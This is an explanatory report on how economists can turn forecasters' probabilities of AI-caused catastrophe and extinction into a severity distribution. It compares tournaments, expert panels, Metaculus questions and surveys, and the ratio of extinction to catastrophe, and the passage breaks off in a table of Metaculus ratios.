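# Estimating how severe an AI catastrophe would be from forecasters' probabilities

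## What a severity distribution is and why economic models use one

AI researchers and professional forecasters have for some years estimated the chance that artificial intelligence will cause mass death. The best-known estimate, nicknamed p(doom), is a single probability, usually of human extinction before 2100. In some forecasting tournaments and surveys, each participant estimates both the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity and the chance that it will cause extinction. An economist can use these two answers to estimate a severity distribution, which gives a probability for every possible death toll, from nobody to everybody.

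Economists want a severity distribution because cost-benefit analysis requires the size of a loss as well as its probability. A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety, or how fast to let the technology spread, weighs money and growth against the number of deaths. The simplest economic models of AI risk allow only two outcomes, a catastrophe that ends everything or no catastrophe.

### The two-state form

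Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, wrote the structure of these models on one line in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”* (2025, though the cover slide carries a 2023 date). Society chooses an action a so as to make this sum as large as possible:

π(a) · C(a) + (1 − π(a)) · N(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of existential catastrophe if society takes action a, C(a) is utility (a measure of how well off people are) if the catastrophe happens, and N(a) is utility if it doesn't.

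Lashkari used the formula to compare two papers by Charles Jones of Stanford. In the 2024 paper, the action is how intensively to use AI. More use makes people richer but also raises π. Utility after a catastrophe is zero. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the action is spending on safety. People get the current period's utility even if a catastrophe occurs, but they get the value of all future periods only if they survive.

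The form is easy to work with, and Lashkari praised the analysis as simple and transparent. But when π is set to the probability of extinction, the formula leaves out disasters that kill only part of humanity. Suppose two hypothetical technologies bring the same economic benefits. Technology A has a 1% chance of causing extinction and otherwise kills nobody. Technology B has the same 1% chance of causing extinction, plus a 5% chance of killing a fifth of humanity. The formula gives them identical scores, even though in a world of 8 billion people the expected death toll is 80 million for A and 160 million for B.

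Adding the 5% to π doesn't fix this, because a two-state model can't represent a disaster that kills many people but not everyone. With π at 6%, the formula treats the death of 1.6 billion people as the death of all 8 billion. Average deaths come out at 480 million, three times the correct figure.

The gap is also large in money. Someone who cares only about staying alive faces a 1% chance of death from technology A and, if deaths fall at random, a 2% chance from B: 1% from extinction, plus a fifth of 5%. Jones values an American life at $10 million, as US agencies do, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Avoiding B's risk would be worth $200,000.

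The economist Judith Chevalier, commenting on Jones's paper in *Existential AI risk* (2025), thought localized AI disasters of intermediate size "completely plausible". She compared them with asteroids, which can destroy a city or a civilization depending on their size. Official asteroid assessments separate the two risks. Chevalier gives yearly odds of about 1 in 20,000 for a local mass-casualty impact and 1 in 700,000 for one that might bring civilization down. Merging those odds into one number would make them less useful for planning a defence against asteroids.

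### Severity, exceedance and the other terms

Severity is the share of the world's population that an event kills, from 0 to 1. An event that kills a fifth of humanity has severity 0.2. Unless stated otherwise, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The main forecasting tournament defines extinction as a human population below 5,000. For a starting population of 8 billion, that is a severity of about 0.9999994, which can safely be treated as 1.

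The exceedance probability, written S(x), is the probability of an event that kills at least a share x of humanity by a given date. For example, S(0.1) is the probability that at least a tenth of humanity dies in such an event, and S(1) is the probability that everyone does. S(x) never rises as x increases, because any event that kills half of humanity also kills at least a tenth. The severity distribution assigns probabilities to the possible severities. It determines S(x) at every x, and the values of S(x) at every x determine the distribution.

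The table adds one more possibility to technology B, a 2% chance of killing half of humanity. All the numbers are invented.

| Severity x | Probability of exactly this severity | Exceedance probability S(x) | Severity × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no deaths) | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 8% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| 1 (extinction) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Each entry in the third column is the sum of the entries in the second column from that row down. For example, the 8% beside severity 0.2 is 5% + 2% + 1%.

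The 1% in the bottom row is the mass at extinction, meaning probability assigned to a severity of exactly 1 rather than spread over nearby values such as 0.97 or 0.99. A smooth curve need not include this mass. If the curve fell to zero as x approached 1, it would imply that AI might kill almost everyone but could never kill everyone. Whether to include the mass depends on how one thinks extinction could happen, since it might come about in a different way from a very large disaster with survivors. The mass is also why the definition of S(x) uses "at least" rather than "more than". Nothing can kill more than 100% of humanity, so with "more than", S(1) would exclude the probability of extinction. At the 10% threshold, the wording matters only if some probability is assigned to exactly 10%.

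Expected mortality is the average share of humanity killed, weighted by probability. It is the sum of the last column, which here is 3%. Each of the three kinds of disaster contributes one percentage point, although one is five times as likely as another.

Severity here counts only deaths, so it leaves out much of what people fear from AI. Lashkari asked about existential catastrophes that do not end in death, giving mass unemployment and concentrated political power as possible examples. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), count permanent human disempowerment as doom alongside extinction, but a permanent takeover that kills no one has severity 0 here. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly treats a catastrophe's immediate severity and its effect on humanity's future potential as separate questions, and a severity distribution addresses only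 the first.

### Expected mortality as an area

There is a second way to get the 3%, and it is the one that matters when the starting material is forecasters' answers. Expected mortality equals the area under the exceedance curve between 0 and 1:

expected mortality = ∫₀¹ S(x) dx

To see why, suppose humanity is divided into a hundred equal groups standing in a line, and any disaster kills groups from the front. The tenth group dies only if the disaster kills at least 10% of humanity, which has probability S(0.1). Likewise, the fiftieth group dies with probability S(0.5). Adding up all hundred probabilities gives the average number of groups lost, and dividing by a hundred gives the average share of humanity lost. As the groups are made smaller and more numerous, this average share approaches the area under the curve.

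In the invented example, the curve is a staircase. Between severity 0 and 0.2 its height is 8%, so the area is 0.2 × 8% = 1.6%. From 0.2 to 0.5 the height is 3%, so the area is 0.3 × 3% = 0.9%. From 0.5 to 1 the height is 1%, so the area is 0.5 × 1% = 0.5%. The total is 3%, as before.

Engineers have long used the same construction for dams and chemical plants, with the number of deaths on the horizontal axis instead of a share. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Risk Curve* calls this an FN curve, defines exceedance as one minus the cumulative distribution, and notes that the area under the curve gives expected fatalities.

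One slip is easy to make. Suppose an economist wants the expected mortality from catastrophes alone, events above the 10% threshold. The area to the right of 0.1 is too small, because a disaster that kills half of humanity also kills the first tenth. The right quantity is

0.1 · S(0.1) + ∫₀.₁¹ S(x) dx

In the example, the first term is 0.8% and the second is 2.2%. They add up to the full 3% because every disaster in the table is above the threshold. Leaving out the first term would undercount the deaths by more than a quarter.

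### When the average is enough

For some economic models, only expected mortality matters, not the rest of the severity distribution. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck built one in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), with pandemics in mind. In their model, deadly events arrive at random, each kills a random fraction of the population, and the survivors go on consuming as before. Martin and Pindyck then ask what share of consumption society would give up permanently to eliminate the threat.

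They model the fraction of people killed with a convenient distribution that has a single parameter, β. The average share killed per event is 1/(β + 1), and the chance that an event kills at least a share x is (1 − x) to the power β. If β is 19, the average event kills 5% of people, about 13.5% of events kill a tenth or more, and roughly one in 520,000 kills half or more. The chance that an event kills everyone is zero for any value of β.

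In the final formulas, though, the effect of deadly events depends only on their frequency multiplied by the average share of the population they kill. Two threats with the same product are equally worth preventing, even if one causes frequent moderate disasters and the other causes rare enormous ones, because Martin and Pindyck add up welfare person by person. The billionth death therefore reduces total welfare as much as the first.

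That assumption is contestable for the most severe outcomes. Chevalier points out that Jones, too, must value extinction as the sum of the individual lives lost, and that societies may not value it this way. Someone who cares about future generations will think extinction is worse than that sum, because it also prevents everyone who would have been born later from existing. For example, a 1% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of losing a fifth of humanity both have an expected mortality of 1%. They are equally bad if only the number of lives lost matters, but the first is worse, perhaps enormously so, for anyone who puts weight on future generations. A model that accommodates both views needs the probability of extinction as well as expected mortality.

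Even an analyst who only wants expected mortality needs a severity distribution, because nobody asks forecasters for expected mortality directly. The analyst has to supply a curve that gives the probability of mortality exceeding each level, then calculate the area under it.

### Why the numbers must come from judgment

Economists can estimate how severe ordinary economic disasters tend to be by counting past ones. In *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters* (2011), Robert Barro and Tao Jin used records that go back to 1870 in some countries. They found 99 falls in consumption of 10% or more across 24 countries, and 157 such falls in GDP across 36. Dividing the number of disasters by the number of disaster-free years gives a probability of about 3.8% a year. The average consumption disaster was a fall of 21.5%, and a histogram of the falls is a severity distribution, measured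 in lost consumption instead of deaths. Even this distribution is uncertain at the extreme end, because data for the very largest disasters tend to be missing.

There are no past AI catastrophes to plot in a histogram. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was still forecasting even the first AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). At the 10% threshold, there are few historical precedents from any cause. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, each of which killed about a fifth of the world's population, but over decades rather than within five years. Growiec and Prettner find "no historical precedents or even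 close analogies" for AI doom, and the expert guesses they collect range from 0% to almost 100%.

The remaining option is to ask people, and one way to do that is to ask for the whole distribution at once. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts spread their probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 AI risks. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the experts gave catastrophic harm an average probability of 21.5% over five years.

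This is a kind of severity distribution, but a poor guide to the largest disasters. The top level starts at a million deaths, roughly 0.01% of humanity, and has no upper limit, so it includes both a bad epidemic and extinction. An event that kills no one also reaches the top level if it causes more than $100 billion in financial losses. The average score for dangerous capabilities, 3.49 out of 5, is an average of levels, so it cannot be converted into a share of people killed.

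### From answers to a model

The other way is to ask threshold questions, each about the exceedance probability at one severity. An economist has to do three things to use the answers.

The first step is to collect forecasters' probabilities, usually at two points, S(0.1) for catastrophe and S(1) for extinction. A forecaster who believed the invented table would answer 8% and 1%. Dividing 1% by 8% gives the extinction ratio, which is one in eight here.

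Next the economist has to draw a curve through the points, because the forecaster's two answers don't determine expected mortality. The forecaster has put 7% on disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity but leave survivors. If all of those barely cross the threshold, expected mortality from catastrophes is about 1.7% (a tenth of 7%, plus the 1% from extinction). If all of them stop just short of extinction, it is close to 8%. The same two answers are therefore consistent with average death tolls that differ almost fivefold.

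Finally, the curve goes into an economic model. The model replaces Lashkari's two terms with one term for each severity, which combines the probability of that severity with the utility of a world that has lost that share of its people. The two-state form is the special case in which all the probability is at severities 0 and 1.

Economists call part of this work calibration, a word forecasters use differently. Economists calibrate a model by choosing its parameters to match outside numbers. Jones, for example, divides a $10 million value of life by yearly consumption of about $56,000 per person and enters the result, around 180, in the model. Growiec and Prettner also use the word this way when they write of calibrating p(doom). A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as she predicts, so that roughly one in ten of the things she calls 10% likely come true. Saeri and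 colleagues use this second meaning when they describe their results as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

An economist can fit a model to a forecaster's probabilities even if the forecaster is badly calibrated. The curve will pass exactly through 8% and 1% whether or not those figures are close to the truth.

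## What forecasters have been asked and what they answered

The newest large survey of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), supplies only one of the two points. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, questions this standing panel in successive waves. The panel has 339 experts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The Institute also questions about 60 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public.

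### The 2026 expert panel

In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe. The threshold for a catastrophe is that, of everyone living when a five-year period begins, over a tenth are dead when it ends. Panelists gave forecasts for three dates and under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. Under slow progress, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while under rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

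The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' forecasts made without any assumption about progress and introduces a set of forecasts made by AI models. The table shows the median forecasts for a catastrophe caused by AI.

| Who forecast, and on what assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
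| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The Institute summarises the difference between the probabilities under slow and rapid progress as roughly fivefold. That is accurate for 2050 and 2100. For 2030, both probabilities are small, but they differ by a factor of more than twelve.

For a catastrophe of the same size from any cause, the experts' median was 10% by 2100, or 15% if AI progress is rapid. The Institute also calculated how much of each expert's total risk came from AI. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. In their written explanations, panelists disagreed about whether an AI disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into taking protective measures.

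None of this gives the probability of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's published summary of Wave 9 includes no question about it. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that Wave 8 was about when human-level AI will arrive and what it will do to society. Its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes Wave 10, which ran in June and July 2026 and covered benefits such as longer lives and faster growth. In reply to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, one of the organisers explained that the Institute tends to study risk in separate projects, for which it can recruit experts on the particular danger.

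Wave 9 included a question about smaller events, to which the median expert gave 62% by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. An event counts if it causes either 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, and forecasters named cyberattacks and faults in critical infrastructure as the most likely causes. The 62% is therefore an upper limit on the experts' probability of 50 deaths, which could be much lower, so it can't be used as a point on the exceedance curve at a severity of 50 deaths out of 8 billion people.

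The figures in the table's last row are the medians of answers that four AI models, GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, gave on 10 September 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web and submits a probability with a short rationale. The models' forecasts for 2050 ran from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The Institute asks about many sizes of harm, as a severity distribution would need, but here too illness or economic damage can count in place of deaths. For example, $220 billion in damage meets the threshold of 100,000 deaths. The launch announcement also lists a question about AI-enabled human disempowerment, but none about extinction.

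### The 2022 tournament

The main source for both thresholds is still the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Institute ran from June to October 2022. Forecasters made their last updates on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The tournament had 169 participants. Rose Hadshar, in an overview of the AI results written with the Institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. These two numbers are probably swapped, since 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. Only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI. Participants forecast in four stages, first alone and then in teams, and wrote explanations of their forecasts. The Institute gave prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

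The first AI question asked for the probability of a catastrophe. The second asked for the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". Both had the same three deadlines. These are the medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
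| Catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

This gives six pairs of medians, one for each group at each date. The expert who gave the median answer on catastrophe may not have given the median answer on extinction, so a pair may not match any one person's opinion.

The AI experts gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, more than double the 5% that the LEAP experts gave in 2026. These were different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

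The Institute asked about other dangers in the same form, which shows how differently the two thresholds can rank them. These are superforecasters' medians for 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
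| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone. Which risk ranks higher therefore depends on whether the forecast is for catastrophe or extinction.

The last row comes from a separate question about all causes together and is not the sum of the rows above. Adding up the individual causes gives about 8% for catastrophe, close to the 9.05% in the last row. For extinction the sum is only 0.47%, less than half of the 1% that superforecasters gave for all causes. The figures are medians, which don't have to add up, and those for pathogens come from a survey after the tournament, because the Forecasting Research Institute's funders worried that discussing biological weapons at length would spread dangerous ideas. Even so, about half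 of the extinction risk has no listed cause. The experts gave higher probabilities for all causes together, 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, according to the Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

That later survey also asked about extinction on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1%, up from 0.225% without the assumption, and the AI experts' was 6%, up from 2%. For extinction by 2200, the medians under the same assumption were 3% and 7%. Hadshar reports no matching question about a catastrophe, so there is no pair of catastrophe and extinction probabilities for a world in which AGI arrives, which is the world that economic models of AI risk are usually about.

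### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasting tournaments normally reward people for being right, but that is impossible for a question that resolves in 2100. So the Institute used reciprocal scoring for every deadline after 2030. Participants gave their own probability and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer. The closer these predictions were to the actual answers, the higher the score.

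Suppose a participant believes that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100. She can still score well if she guesses that the typical superforecaster will say something near 0.4%. The score doesn't test her own 10% estimate or give her a reason to change it. The method rests on the hope that people who understand a subject also understand how other thoughtful people will see it, so that skill at predicting others' answers is a sign of understanding the subject.

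If that hope is justified, the risk figures should come down, because the best predictors of other people's views were less worried. These are the medians for the top fifth of scorers in each group:

| Outcome caused by AI | Top fifth of | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (16 people) | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts (5 people) | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% |
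| Extinction | Superforecasters (16 people) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| Extinction | AI experts (5 people) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

Restricting the sample in this way lowers AI experts' probability of a catastrophe by 2100 to a quarter of its former value, and their probability of extinction to less than a tenth of its former value, but the restricted sample has only five people. The superforecasters' high scores may also reflect their familiarity with one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts' answers, and their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a small community that has spent years discussing forecasts together.

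*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, adds that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. That would lower their reciprocal scores whether or not they are right about AI. Four months of argument, with money for persuading others, changed neither side's views much.

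### Metaculus and the 2008 survey

Metaculus, a website where volunteers post probabilities and earn points for accuracy, asks about large death tolls in a chain of questions. The first is whether the human population will fall by at least 10% over a period of five years or less this century. The second is whether such a fall, if it happens, will be mainly the result of deploying AI. The third is whether an AI catastrophe of this kind, if it happens, will cut the population by 95% or more.

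In early 2025 the community's answers were 33%, 40% and 50%. Multiplying the first two gives the probability of an AI catastrophe:

0.33 × 0.40 = 13.2%

Multiplying by the third gives the probability that AI kills at least 95% of humanity. This step is an illustration, not a figure that Metaculus publishes:

0.132 × 0.50 = 6.6%

A chain has a clear advantage over separate questions because the probability calculated for the second event can't be larger than the first event's, since a conditional probability is never above 100%. Separate questions can get contradictory answers. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, traders at about the same time gave 55% to an AI disaster killing at least 1,000 people before 2029 and 56% to one killing at least 10,000.

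The disadvantage is that multiplying the answers also multiplies the disagreement between forecasters. On the three Metaculus questions, the middle half of forecasters ranged from 14% to 52%, 15% to 75% and 15% to 87.5%. A forecaster at the bottom of all three ranges would put the chance of AI killing 95% of humanity at 0.3%, while one at the top of all three would put it at 34%.

A 95% loss would leave 400 million people alive, more than the present population of the United States. On a separate Metaculus question, forecasters in early 2025 gave a 2% chance that AI would reduce the population to below 5,000. If all these forecasts could be combined into one distribution, AI would be more than twice as likely to cause a loss somewhere between 95% and near-total extinction (4.6%) as to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive (2%). Few people who worry about AI describe a future like that, so the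 numbers probably reflect different groups answering different questions. The forecasts also change over time. Hadshar's comparison table, compiled after the tournament, lists Metaculus at 3.99% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and at 1.9% in the extinction column.

People were asked about more than one death toll before either website existed. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, surveyed people attending a conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimates were a 5% probability that superintelligent AI would kill at least a billion people by 2100 and a 5% probability that it would cause extinction by then. Taken literally, these medians imply no chance of an AI disaster that kills a billion people without causing extinction. The poll was informal and respondents had no incentive to answer carefully, so it is now mostly of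 historical interest, as a record of early opinion.

### Surveys that merge extinction with something else

The most widely quoted figures on AI risk can't supply even one point. They come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, sent out that October, had 2,778 respondents. One question asked them to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst category was about 5%, the same as in 2022.

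That wording gives human extinction only as an example, so a respondent may also have been thinking of permanent dictatorship, or of a disaster that left a few million survivors. Another question in the survey was about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A bloodless takeover would count here, although its severity is 0. If a researcher answers 5%, her probability of extinction could be anything from 0% to 5%.

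AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the results have been slow to appear. Katja Grace, who leads it, wrote in July 2025 that they "should be out soon". She was replying to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), a forum post asking for newer surveys. AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as coming soon that October.

The wording that combines extinction with permanent disempowerment has spread to other surveys. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential-risk research gave a median probability of 25% for either outcome before 2100. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers and compared their answers with those of 1,321 human researchers. Neither survey gives separate probabilities for extinction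 and disempowerment.

A small project from 2023 used a far more precise definition but still produced no pair of estimates. In April and May of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between opponents. It asked 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find the source of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%.

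An existential catastrophe here meant either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant that for at least a million years the human population stays below one million, or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars. The population test corresponds to a loss of at least 99.99% of humanity. The economic test has no fixed death toll, since in principle many people could live on at a very low income. The million-year duration makes sense if the worry is the loss of humanity's future, but it doesn't help in counting deaths.

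The same participants also gave a single probability for a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a fall in population of half or more, and very low average life satisfaction. The sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%. The Institute took this as a sign that the two groups disagree more about when and how AI will go badly than about whether it will. A separate probability for losing half the population would have been a valuable middle point on the exceedance curve, but the question combined that outcome with low life satisfaction.

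In its study of conditional trees, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for early events that would change people's minds about AI risk. It asked about extinction caused by AI by 2100, but included no question about smaller catastrophes for comparison.

### Five levels of harm

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which the same experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. It had three rounds in late 2025. For each of the 24 risks, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm that might occur between 2025 and 2030, instead of answering questions about separate thresholds. They did this for two scenarios. The first was business as usual, with no additional measures against AI risk. In the second, governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions.

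MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the results as an interactive chart, defines the levels in ten separate categories of harm. In the category of physical harm they run as follows:

| Level | Physical harm |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No injuries, or minor ones |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths |
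| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |

Experts had to use the highest level that a risk reached in any of ten categories, only one of which was physical harm. A risk can therefore reach the top level through total surveillance, a worldwide breakdown of trust or the permanent entrenchment of authoritarian rule. If physical harm were the only category, each expert's points would convert directly into a five-step severity distribution, and the top two levels together would give roughly the probability of a hundred deaths or more.

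Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability above 10% for the top level. Saeri and colleagues report that experts put all 24 above 5%. These are very high numbers for a five-year period. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability that at least one would turn catastrophic by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The risks surely overlap, so 85% is an illustration of what the answers would mean when combined and not an estimate.

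The LEAP forecasts can usefully be compared with the Delphi study's because LEAP's harm event and the Delphi study's top level share a financial threshold of $100 billion. The median LEAP expert gave the harm event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does happen, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. That implies a probability of about 15% by 2031, counting every kind of harm from AI. Delphi participants gave a single risk, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, a 21.5% chance of reaching the top level over a similar period. Some of the difference must come from the extra ways of reaching that level, such as surveillance. Some may come from the format, since people dividing 100 points among five boxes may be reluctant to leave one almost empty. The 0.3% that LEAP experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 would be less than a third of one point.

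### The definitions on one scale

The definitions in these questions differ widely in severity. The conversions below assume a world population of 8 billion, or about 6.7 billion for the 2008 survey.

| Question | Outcome | Lowest severity that counts as deaths |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP harm event | 50 deaths, or $100 billion in damage | 0.000000006 |
| Delphi top level | Over 1 million deaths, or other extreme harm | 0.000125 |
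| LEAP and XPT catastrophe | More than 10% die within five years | 0.1 |
| Metaculus catastrophe | Population falls by 10% within five years | about 0.1 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 1 billion deaths | 0.15 |
| Metaculus, third link | Population falls by 95% | about 0.95 |
| 2023 collapse, population test | Under 1 million people for a million years | about 0.9999 |
| XPT extinction | Population below 5,000 | 0.9999994 |
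| AI Impacts | Extinction or lasting disempowerment | none |

The table has no entries between 0.15 and 0.95. The adversarial collaboration included a 50% threshold, which would fall in this range, but the Institute did not report it separately. So forecasters have given almost no direct evidence about disasters that kill, say, a third or two-thirds of humanity.

Similar definitions can also set very different thresholds for slow disasters. About 60 million people die in an ordinary year, which over five years comes to nearly 4% of the world's population. On a literal reading of LEAP's question about catastrophes from any cause, those deaths count towards the 10%, so a disaster would have to add only about another 6%. The Metaculus question is about the size of the population, which normally grows by around 4% in five years. To leave the population 10% smaller, a disaster spread over the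 whole period would have to cause deaths or prevent births equal to about 14% of the population. For a sudden disaster, the two definitions are nearly equivalent.

Forecasters also have to decide when AI counts as the cause of a disaster. Wave 9 required AI to be the direct cause, and some panelists objected that by 2100 AI will be so involved in everything that hardly any catastrophe could be free of it. The Metaculus question about a population below 5,000 counts any event that would have been extremely unlikely without substantial involvement of AI in the preceding year. Suppose terrorists use a chatbot to help design a virus that kills a fifth of humanity. If they couldn't have designed it without the chatbot, the attack would easily meet a test like Metaculus's. But two careful forecasters who agreed about how likely the attack was could still disagree about whether AI "directly caused"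 the deaths.

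## The ratio of extinction to catastrophe, and how much it varies

Anything that reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people also kills more than a tenth of it. The extinction ratio, S(1) / S(0.1) for the same cause and deadline, is therefore the conditional probability that an AI catastrophe, if one happens, causes extinction. A forecaster with a ratio of 0 thinks any AI catastrophe would stop short of extinction, while one with a ratio of 1 thinks AI will either kill less than a tenth of humanity or drive it extinct.

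This interpretation of the ratio is slightly less exact when the deadline is distant. If AI killed a fifth of humanity in 2040 and everyone else in 2080, both a catastrophe and extinction would have occurred by 2100, although the first catastrophe did not cause extinction. When the probabilities are small, the chance of two disasters hardly affects the ratio, unless one disaster makes the next much more likely.

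Economists need the ratio because forecasts often give only one of the two probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel, for example, gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 but no probability of extinction. To build a severity distribution from that 2%, economists have to take the ratio from another source.

### Ratios from the 2022 tournament

The table divides the tournament's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe, both as reported by Hadshar. The ratios are illustrative. "Top fifth" again refers to reciprocal scores.

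| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| AI experts | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| Top fifth of AI experts (5 people) | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The highest ratio in the table is almost 60 times the lowest. If an economist starts from the expert panel's 2% probability of catastrophe by 2050, the probability of extinction by then is about 1 in 11,500 with the lowest ratio in the 2050 column and about 1 in 230 with the highest.

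Among superforecasters as a whole, the ratio rises from 0.01 for 2030 to almost 0.2 for 2100. The 2100 figure covers the whole period from 2022, but subtracting the 2050 medians from the 2100 medians gives a rough ratio for the later decades alone. Between those dates, the superforecasters' medians rise by 1.40 percentage points for catastrophe and 0.35 for extinction, a ratio of 0.25. The AI experts' medians rise by 7 points and 1.9 points, a ratio of 0.27. The two groups differ fivefold on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe after 2050, but they nearly agree on how likely such a catastrophe is to end in extinction. Their ratios for the period before 2050 are much further apart.

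The ratios for the top fifths vary erratically. For 2030, the best-scoring superforecasters have a ratio of 0.1, ten times that of superforecasters in general. Both groups had the same median for extinction, one in a million, but the best-scoring group's median for catastrophe was ten times lower. At that level, a forecaster who types 0.0002% for extinction instead of 0.0001% doubles her ratio while changing her estimate of the risk by one in a million. The 2030 column is therefore a weak basis for conclusions, and so is the last row, which is based on five people.

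### Ratios on Metaculus

Metaculus forecasters have given much higher ratios when answering the last of their three chained questions, which uses a 95% loss of population instead of extinction. The question is part of Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019). Its full definition allows 25 years for the population to fall by 95%, provided that the first 10% is lost within five years.

| Date | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI cuts population by 95% | Ratio |
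|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9.7% | 7.5% | 0.77 |
| 2021, weighted | 3.99% | 1.88% | 0.47 |
| June 2022, weighted | 3.06% | 1.56% | 0.51 |
| September 2023, weighted | 6.16% | 3.39% | 0.55 |
| Early 2025 | 13.2% | 6.6% | 0.50 |

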